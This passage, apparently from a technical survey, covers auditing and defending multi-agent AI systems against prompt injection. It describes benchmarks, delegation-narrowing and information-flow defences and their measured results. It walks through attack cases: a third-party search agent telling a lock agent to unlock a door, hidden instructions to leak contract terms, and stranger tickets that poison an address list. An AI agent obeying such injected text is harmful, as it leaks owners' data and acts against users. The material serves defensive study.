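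*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, tests agents over sequences of sessions. Hostile text enters through one tool result in a chosen session, and the test follows its effects through the rest of the sequence. The main collection has 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 sequences mix tasks from four fields and run for 5 to 60 sessions. In a further version, the agent first fills its memory with old, harmless conversations, since a real agent rarely meets hostile text with an empty memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* reports that the same agent's safety can change substantially as its memory fills. To check for this, an auditor can save copies of the memory at several points and run the same tasks with each.

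Long tests require many sessions. With 60 sessions per trial, 300 trials take 18,000 sessions for one condition. The auditor can run fewer sessions by starting some trials partway through the route, for example with an outside address already on the list, to see whether Mailer uses it. The auditor still needs to run some trials of the full route, because an address entered neatly by hand may differ from what Builder would write.

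### When the result misleads

If the test ticket asks for something obviously criminal, the model may refuse because it recognises the harm, even though it would have followed a more ordinary instruction from the same stranger. Kurakin and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their attacker harmless goals. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker's injected instruction is to record health data. If the agent records the data, it has obeyed the wrong person. The auditor can do the same at the support desk by asking Builder to add a harmless but unauthorised entry to the list. The auditor should still test the forbidden effect as well, because a refusal on grounds of harm also protects the owner.

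Each trial should be a whole sequence of tickets, with a reset only at the end. The auditor has to reset the copy's memory between trials so that they all start from the same state, but resetting it after every ticket can hide an attack completely, because it removes changes that later tickets would have built on. With the invented rates for Records, Builder and Mailer (20%, 10% and 90%), a single ticket causes a leak 1.8% of the time, so 75 one-ticket trials would have a 26% chance of producing no leak. In the live system, where the changed address list persists, the same attack would probably succeed within thirty tickets.

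The test copy's memory settings should also match the live system's. Dash (2026) reports in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. A copy that saves less than the live system, perhaps to cut testing costs, will therefore make the live system look safer than it is.

The copy may also lack a channel that the live system has. If a developer copies the agents from Google's repository but not the program that watches for comments, the sorting agent in the copy can't call the powerful one. A service for installing software is also easy to leave out, because few people think of it as a way for agents to communicate. An extra channel in the copy, on the other hand, produces false alarms. For example, the test logs become a channel if the auditor keeps them in a folder that all the agents can read. Before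 the first trial, the auditor should have each agent leave a harmless marker everywhere it can write, in both the copy and the live system, and compare where the other agents find it.

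## Limiting what can pass from one agent to another

Once a test shows that a route works, the owner has to block it without stopping the agents' ordinary work. The easiest way is to remove the channel if nobody needs it, which requires no new software and works however the model behaves. If the agents need the channel, the owner has to restrict what they can do with the text they receive.

### Removing and narrowing channels

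Ji and colleagues attacked a home system built on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which every message goes to all the agents. The user had installed a web-search agent from an outside supplier. It had hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before each search, and the lock agent did so. A web search never requires a message to the lock, so the user could have blocked messages from the search agent to the lock agent without affecting searches. Replacing broadcasts with direct messages would not have been enough, because the attack also worked on a framework whose agents message each other individually.

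Settings should also be kept where no agent can change them. At the four-agent support desk, moving the list of approved addresses out of the repository blocks the leak, but an employee then has to maintain the list. Hooks and start-up scripts need the same protection, because in the configuration attacks on coding agents, one successful write affected every later session.

If the work requires a channel between agents, the owner can often restrict what it carries. Suppose Builder needs to learn from Triage which product a ticket is about. If the software between them accepts only one of twelve product names, a stranger may still get Triage to pick the wrong product but can't use the channel to send Builder any other text. In tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, models that needed only an address from a message happened to discard the command attached to it. Ordinary software that enforces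 a fixed format would discard the command every time.

An owner can only remove channels that somebody has found. OpenAI's test agents, for example, turned a service for installing software into a message board. Other channels have to stay because the agents need them to do their work. Agents on a support desk have to read what strangers write, so at least one of them will always be exposed to hostile text.

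### Delegation that only narrows permissions

An agent that hands its own credential to a sub-agent hands over everything the credential allows. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a program outside the model that issues a narrower grant instead. Each grant states who holds it and for what purpose, which kinds of data, operations and destinations it covers, and how many further times the holder may delegate. A child grant must serve the parent's purpose and satisfy

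data(child) ⊆ data(parent)

operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)

destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)

depth(child) < depth(parent).

Suppose an orchestrator summarises a confidential contract and a worker formats the summary. The worker is allowed to transform the text and return it to the user. If the contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send the confidential terms to an outside address, the program blocks the transfer because that address is not one of the worker's permitted destinations. The worker also can't create a helper with access to the address.

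CAPMAS does the same with macaroons, the capability tokens to which any holder can add restrictions. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use a chain of codes:

s₀ = HMAC(secret, "request 123")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "projects only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code, and in practice nobody can recover the key from the code. An agent that holds s₁ can add the restriction "read only" and pass on s₂. The agent that receives s₂ can't recover s₁, so it can't remove the restriction. Only the company's central permission service knows the secret. Before a tool acts, it sends the token to this service, which recomputes the chain. The service allows the action only if every restriction permits it and the user and every agent in the chain have the necessary permission.

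The chain lists the agents that handled the token, but not the people whose text those agents read. If an employee asks an orchestrator to work through the day's tickets, the token names the employee, the orchestrator and Builder, but not the stranger who wrote the ticket. The three it names are all allowed to edit the repository. CAPMAS also has a language model compare the final action with the original request, which may catch the stranger's edit, but Veski and colleagues describe this check as heuristic. They also assume that the agents' code isn't malicious, since a malicious agent could enter a more privileged agent's name in the chain.

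Adding a restriction this way took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for OAuth token exchange, the standard method that contacts the central service at each delegation. Users would hardly notice the difference today, because a request took 10.8 seconds on average in ten runs of the full prototype, and the language model accounted for about ten of those seconds.

Narrowing also depends on the first grant, because no later step can correct one that is too broad. In DelegateGuard, a trusted program derives this grant from the user's task. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside destination to the grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the program that enforced the grants had not changed. CAPMAS compares the user's request with descriptions of all available permissions and grants the closest matches. Choosing from more than 3,100 permissions, it excluded 99.5%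 of the unnecessary ones but left out something the task required in about 9% of cases.

### CapScope's test on coding agents

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tests how much it helps to divide permissions among agents instead of only limiting them for the task as a whole. The paper's system, CapScope, first uses a language model to predict which files and commands a repair will need. This model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, so hostile text inside a file can't influence it. Ordinary software then sets the predicted permissions as the limit for the whole task. Each sub-agent receives some of these permissions, and the software checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

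An orchestrator coordinated the repair, a runner ran the tests, a patcher edited the code, and a verifier ran the tests again. The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug, and five locations for the hostile text: the project's description, an instruction file for agents, a skill file, a comment in the code, and the test output. The text was an instruction to run a utility or write to a project file, which might be reasonable in another task but wasn't part of this one. Each condition had 75 runs, three for each combination of project and location.

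| Permissions | Injected effect occurred | Repairs completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The last two rows are the most informative. A shared policy has to allow code edits because the repair requires them, so the runner may edit the code too. Under CapScope, only the patcher may edit the code, so the runner can't carry out an instruction in the test output to change it. The model was no less susceptible to injection under CapScope, since it still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs.

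All three successful attacks came through the instruction file for agents. Bouras and colleagues attribute such failures either to a grant that was broader than the sub-agent's job required or to hostile text that influenced the orchestrator's choice of what to grant. In the second case, the orchestrator becomes a confused deputy for permissions, because the attacker uses the orchestrator's right to grant them.

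Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time. In two, the initial model call left out the permission to edit the code. In the other two, the runner worked out the right edit but had no permission to make it, and its proposal never reached the patcher. An orchestrator that forwarded the runner's proposals might have saved these two repairs, but it could also have forwarded an injected edit to the patcher, which has permission to make it. Separate permissions therefore block this route only if the agents don't relay each other's requests too readily.

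Runs took more than twice as long as they did without restrictions, partly because agents kept repeating calls that the software had refused. The median was lower, at 208 seconds. Bouras and colleagues tested one model, qwen3.5-flash, on five small repairs, and they note that large changes to a program may require permissions that are harder to predict. CapScope doesn't keep data confidential, since a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move a secret. It also can't control what a permitted command does. For example, running the tests executes the project's own code, so the agents still need a sandbox.

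### When the permitted destination is public

Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacks in which agents could exchange messages and try again after a refusal. Without restrictions, data leaked in 38 of them. With DelegateGuard, data leaked in nine, and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks. The nine successful attacks were all of the test's attacks on code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment in a public repository.

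They prove that no better choice of permissions would have prevented this. Suppose a rule depends on who is acting, the purpose, the kind of data and the destination, but not on the content of the message. If it permits a harmless public comment, it must also permit one that contains the secret, because the two differ only in content. Anyone who can see the destination can then read the secret.

A filter that blocks any message containing the secret closes this gap but also blocks legitimate messages. In a related test with scripted agents, such a filter stopped every leak, but the group completed only 20% of its ordinary tasks because much of the work consisted of sending confidential text to people entitled to it. In the same test, a simple list of permitted destinations prevented leaks as well as DelegateGuard did. DelegateGuard also blocked all of ten further cases, while the list blocked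 none. In five of these, an agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

### What frameworks enforce by default

Developers who want any of this usually have to add it themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found no default limits on delegation in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They also examined the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP is somewhat better because it ties each credential to one server, so a credential for the calendar doesn't work for payroll, and the server checks the credential without relying on the model. But MCP doesn't require permissions to narrow at each delegation, and it doesn't record how they passed from one agent to another.

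Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. They also cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, whose operators often hadn't turned on the standard's protections. More than 40% of the servers offered tools without any authentication.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a small program that narrows credentials at each step. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it received its parent's credential. They chose the total of 8,100, so the ratio doesn't predict the benefit for a real company. More usefully, they found that a sub-agent's reach depended on the size of its task rather than the size of the system. They also report that the program stops confused deputies, but it can do this only when the misuse falls outside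 the grant. A billing agent allowed to issue refunds could still issue one that a stranger requested.

### Following information from its source

To catch the stranger's refund, the software has to track where the request came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which does this for a single agent with two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a plan of tool calls. The second can extract information from untrusted text, such as e-mails, but can't call tools. A program carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks each call against policies the developer has written. An instruction in an e-mail can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never sees the e-mail.

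Injected text may still change the details of a step. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asks CaMeL to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker has added a line to the message that gives a different ID. CaMeL follows the correct plan but gives the attacker access. A policy against taking IDs from messages would stop the attack, but it would also block the homeowner's request.

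SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues propose, follows information through several agents. It draws a graph of each task, with an arrow whenever a user, agent, tool or database passes something on. The owner labels agents and databases as trusted or unfiltered, and tools by what they do and how sensitive they are. Rules then forbid certain paths. One says, in effect:

unfiltered agent → anything → tool above low sensitivity: deny

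In the smart-home attack, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the tool that opens the door. SEAgent blocks the tool call regardless of what the message said or how the lock agent rephrased it.

In single-agent tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39% of the time without protection and never with SEAgent. For attacks on groups, Ji and colleagues present only the smart-home case, because they knew of no large benchmark. They also measured how well groups of five and nine agents did their ordinary work with SEAgent installed, but they switched off the labels and rules for this test, so the results show the overhead but not how much legitimate work the rules would block. A well-connected group would probably have more false alarms than a single agent, since it has more paths that match a rule.

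The labels are also fixed in advance and apply to a whole tool or database, so they work poorly for shared notes. If the owner labels the notes as trusted, the system treats a stranger's text as trusted when an agent reads it there in a later task. If the owner labels them as unfiltered, an agent that has read any entry can't use a sensitive tool, even if an employee wrote that entry.

### Requiring permission from everyone who influenced an action

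Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, replace such labels with the names of the people and agents whose information reached the action. They call these principals. Their rule allows an action only if every one of those principals could perform it under the organisation's existing permissions. For principals u₁ to uₙ,

allowed(u₁, …, uₙ) = allowed(u₁) ∩ … ∩ allowed(uₙ).

Under this rule, each new influence can only remove capabilities, whereas in a static capability model agents pool their permissions, so each new member can only add to what the group can do.

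Suppose a stranger sends the support desk a ticket asking it to add an address to the approved list. Triage copies the ticket into the notes, where the stranger is still recorded as its author. When Builder reads the note, the stranger is recorded as someone who has influenced Builder's actions. Builder then can't edit the approved list, because the stranger isn't allowed to edit it.

| What Builder has read before the edit | Who influenced it | Edit of the address list |
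|---|---|---|
| an employee's request | the employee | allowed |
| the ticket in the notes | the stranger | refused |
| an employee's request and the ticket | both | refused |

The employee in the table has permission to edit the list. Nobody has to decide whether the ticket is hostile, and no wording can help the attacker. The third row shows the drawback, because the employee's request may be unrelated to the ticket that Builder read.

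Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents every action that one of its influencers couldn't perform, provided five assumptions hold:

1. Every action that has an outside effect goes through the check.
2. The record names everyone whose input influenced the action, including those who only influenced the choice of tool, recipient or next step. A copied text keeps its original authors.
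3. The software applies the rule correctly.
4. The software carries out exactly the action it checked, and the permissions don't change between the check and the action.
5. The list of influencers is complete enough to use, meaning that it contains at least one principal and no unknown author.

The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the result. The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a gateway that forwards one trusted person's message and holds back another's. The gateway changes what the model decides, but the record lists only the author of the message that arrived. An orchestrator that chooses which reports to pass on could have the same effect.

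The theorem also doesn't cover messages, which Conflux handles under separate disclosure rules, or permissions that one principal delegates to another. Its model has several principals who influence one action, but no agents that delegate, watch each other or collude. The theorem therefore supports a design principle for groups of agents, but doesn't prove that a particular system is safe.

They built two programs to look for violations. SLED receives a simplified description of a defence and tries every action a model could propose, up to a fixed number of steps, without running a language model. SLED-V uses automated solvers to examine the rules themselves. Its reference example has one principal, one action and one permission, so a positive result there is weak evidence about a company with hundreds of each. Both programs test the description, not the software a company runs. They also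 used AgentDojo, but only for tasks where the agent read information and changed nothing, so the rule had no actions to block.

### What happens when an outsider's text spreads

Each text an agent writes is labeled with the names of everyone who influenced the agent. If the agent has read even one ticket from an outsider, the label on its next note includes the outsider's name, and so does the label on anything another agent writes after reading that note.

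Suppose 5% of the notes derive from outside text, and each agent reads 20 random notes before writing a new one. The chance that at least one of the 20 derives from outside text is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so about 64% of the notes in the next batch will be affected. An agent that reads 20 notes from that batch will almost certainly read an affected one. If agents inherit the restrictions on the outside sender, who is only allowed to send tickets, then after two rounds the agents can do almost nothing else, and the support desk can't answer the ticket.

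The owner can soften this by giving strangers a narrow permission of their own, such as the ability to trigger a reply to their own address. The desk can then answer tickets, but the permission doesn't limit what the reply says, so a reply could contain another customer's data. The owner can also keep outside text in a separate file that only the agents handling tickets can read. This has few drawbacks, and the other agents lose no permissions.

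The order of work matters too. Builder can finish the employee's edit and read the tickets afterwards. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose planning tasks this way, but their example contains a mistake. Two people each provide a document. The first person may perform only the first of two actions, and the second person only the second. In the plan, one agent reads the first document, performs the first action, then reads the second document and performs the second action. Their own rule blocks the second action, because the agent has been influenced by the first person, who may not perform that action. The plan works if a separate agent, which has never seen the first document, does the second half. This is a good reason to divide work among agents, as long as the first agent doesn't brief the second.

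### Approval and what it reopens

Sometimes the work requires a stranger's information, such as when a new supplier writes in and somebody has to add its address to the list. The owner then needs an authorised way to remove the stranger from the record. Security researchers use "declassification" for releasing secret data to people who couldn't otherwise see it, and "endorsement" for accepting untrusted data as trusted. Adding the supplier requires an endorsement, for example from an employee who checks the address and approves it. The employee then takes responsibility for the edit, and Builder can make it.

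This restores the useful action but also reopens the route that action is part of. If a reviewer wrongly approves one hostile request in fifty, and the decisions are independent, an attacker who sends fifty has about a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The attacker may also influence what the reviewer sees. In the refund example, a person who read only the mail agent's summary would have had no reason to object. The approval screen should therefore show the original text and the exact change, and it should be produced by software rather than by the agent requesting approval.

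Permanent approvals weaken these limits further. When one of SEAgent's rules asks the user for a decision, the user can answer "always allow this pattern", which creates a lasting exception for that path. Text from someone else may later take the same path. In one set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when an agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest removing these alarms by labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would create a similar exception. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let a stranger's text influence a patient's records.

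An automatic endorsement is safer when it lets little information through. If a program reduces each ticket to one of twelve product names, a stranger who writes a ticket can influence later work only through which name is chosen. The owner still has to make sure that none of the twelve names triggers something harmful by itself.

### Taking permissions back

Permissions that an agent needs for one step often stay in force for the whole task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent changing how a program handles timeouts. The agent starts with access to one file and its tests. When it finds that a second file also has to change, it requests access, and a program called PORTICO grants the request under a rule written in advance. PORTICO withdraws access to the second file once the tests pass. After that, the agent can no longer use that access, even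 though it still remembers the file's name and contents.

PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse such a permission, while an otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten. The other system had no means of refusing, so the comparison mostly confirms that PORTICO works as designed. The result is still relevant to prompt injection, because an agent may read hostile text after finishing the step that needed the permission. The owner has to write down in advance which permissions a task may need and what event ends them, which is easier for repairing code than for answering letters.

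In a group, the owner also has to withdraw whatever the agent passed on. DelegateGuard cancels all the grants that descend from a cancelled one, so a worker that becomes active late can't continue a task the user has stopped. Cancelling grants doesn't affect information, so a password in the shared notes keeps working until somebody changes it at the service that accepts it.

Withdrawal also takes time to have an effect, and agents act fast. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares ways of limiting the damage in the meantime. If a credential lasts a minute, an agent that performs 100 operations per second can perform up to 6,000 after the owner cancels the credential. If the owner sends out a cancellation that arrives in five seconds, the agent can perform up to 500. Parakhin proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of operations, such as 50, which the agent can't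 exceed however fast it works.

The simulation reproduces these numbers exactly, as expected, because they follow from the formulas. At 100 operations per second, a credential that lasts half a second would also allow 50 operations and would need renewing just as often. The advantage of counting operations is that the limit still holds if the agent speeds up. However, the limit applies to each permission of each agent, so a hundred agents could still perform 5,000 operations. For payments or deletions, even one operation may be too many, and the tool should check with the central service every time. Tools in CAPMAS already check each token with that service before they act.

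### Training models or limiting them from outside

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into training models to resist injection and how much into limits that hold even when a model follows an injected instruction. The best evidence for training is that reused attacks rarely work on recent models, as Kurakin and colleagues found, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing to injections in the experiment by Odersky and colleagues, even when the secrets were unprotected. Companies can benefit from training without writing rules or labeling their tools, and the protection extends to messages between agents that no rule covers.

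Another argument for judgement doesn't depend on any particular model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that two actions may both be permitted when the user wanted only one of them, and a rule based only on permissions can't distinguish them. DelegateGuard's leaks through public comments are an example. Outside limits also rely on models more than their supporters sometimes admit. A language model predicts the permissions in CapScope, and another proposed the labels in the tests of SEAgent, though people checked those. But these models run before any hostile text arrives.

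The first argument for outside limits is that adaptive attackers got past most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and sometimes past even the most robust models in Kurakin and colleagues' test. Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that a system is secure only if a completely hijacked agent still can't exceed its permissions. CapScope provides the clearest measurement: the model proposed the injected action in 34 runs and carried it out in three. Paul and Nandy's results for four defences also support outside limits, but only against a fixed set of attacks. Tran-Truong and colleagues found that two models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases. This is weaker evidence because the models had only seven and three billion parameters and poorly represent the strongest models of 2026.

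Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also argue that training can't provide a guarantee. An employee who may order an action and an attacker who may not could write identical documents. A defence that considers only the words the model receives has to make the same decision about both, so it will be wrong about one. Only a record kept outside the model can distinguish the two cases.

A limit outside the model is therefore more reliable when the owner can describe the harm by who asked, what data is involved and where the data goes. Better training is no reason to leave it out. The harm can be described this way for the support desk's address list and most payments, but not for a public code review, where harmful and useful comments differ only in content.

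Using both helps less against an attacker who knows the rules. If a model follows 5% of hostile texts and the rules stop 90% of the resulting actions, only 0.5% of attacks should succeed, provided the two are independent. But an attacker who knows the rules will ask for something they permit, so the rules stop nothing and the success rate goes back to 5%.
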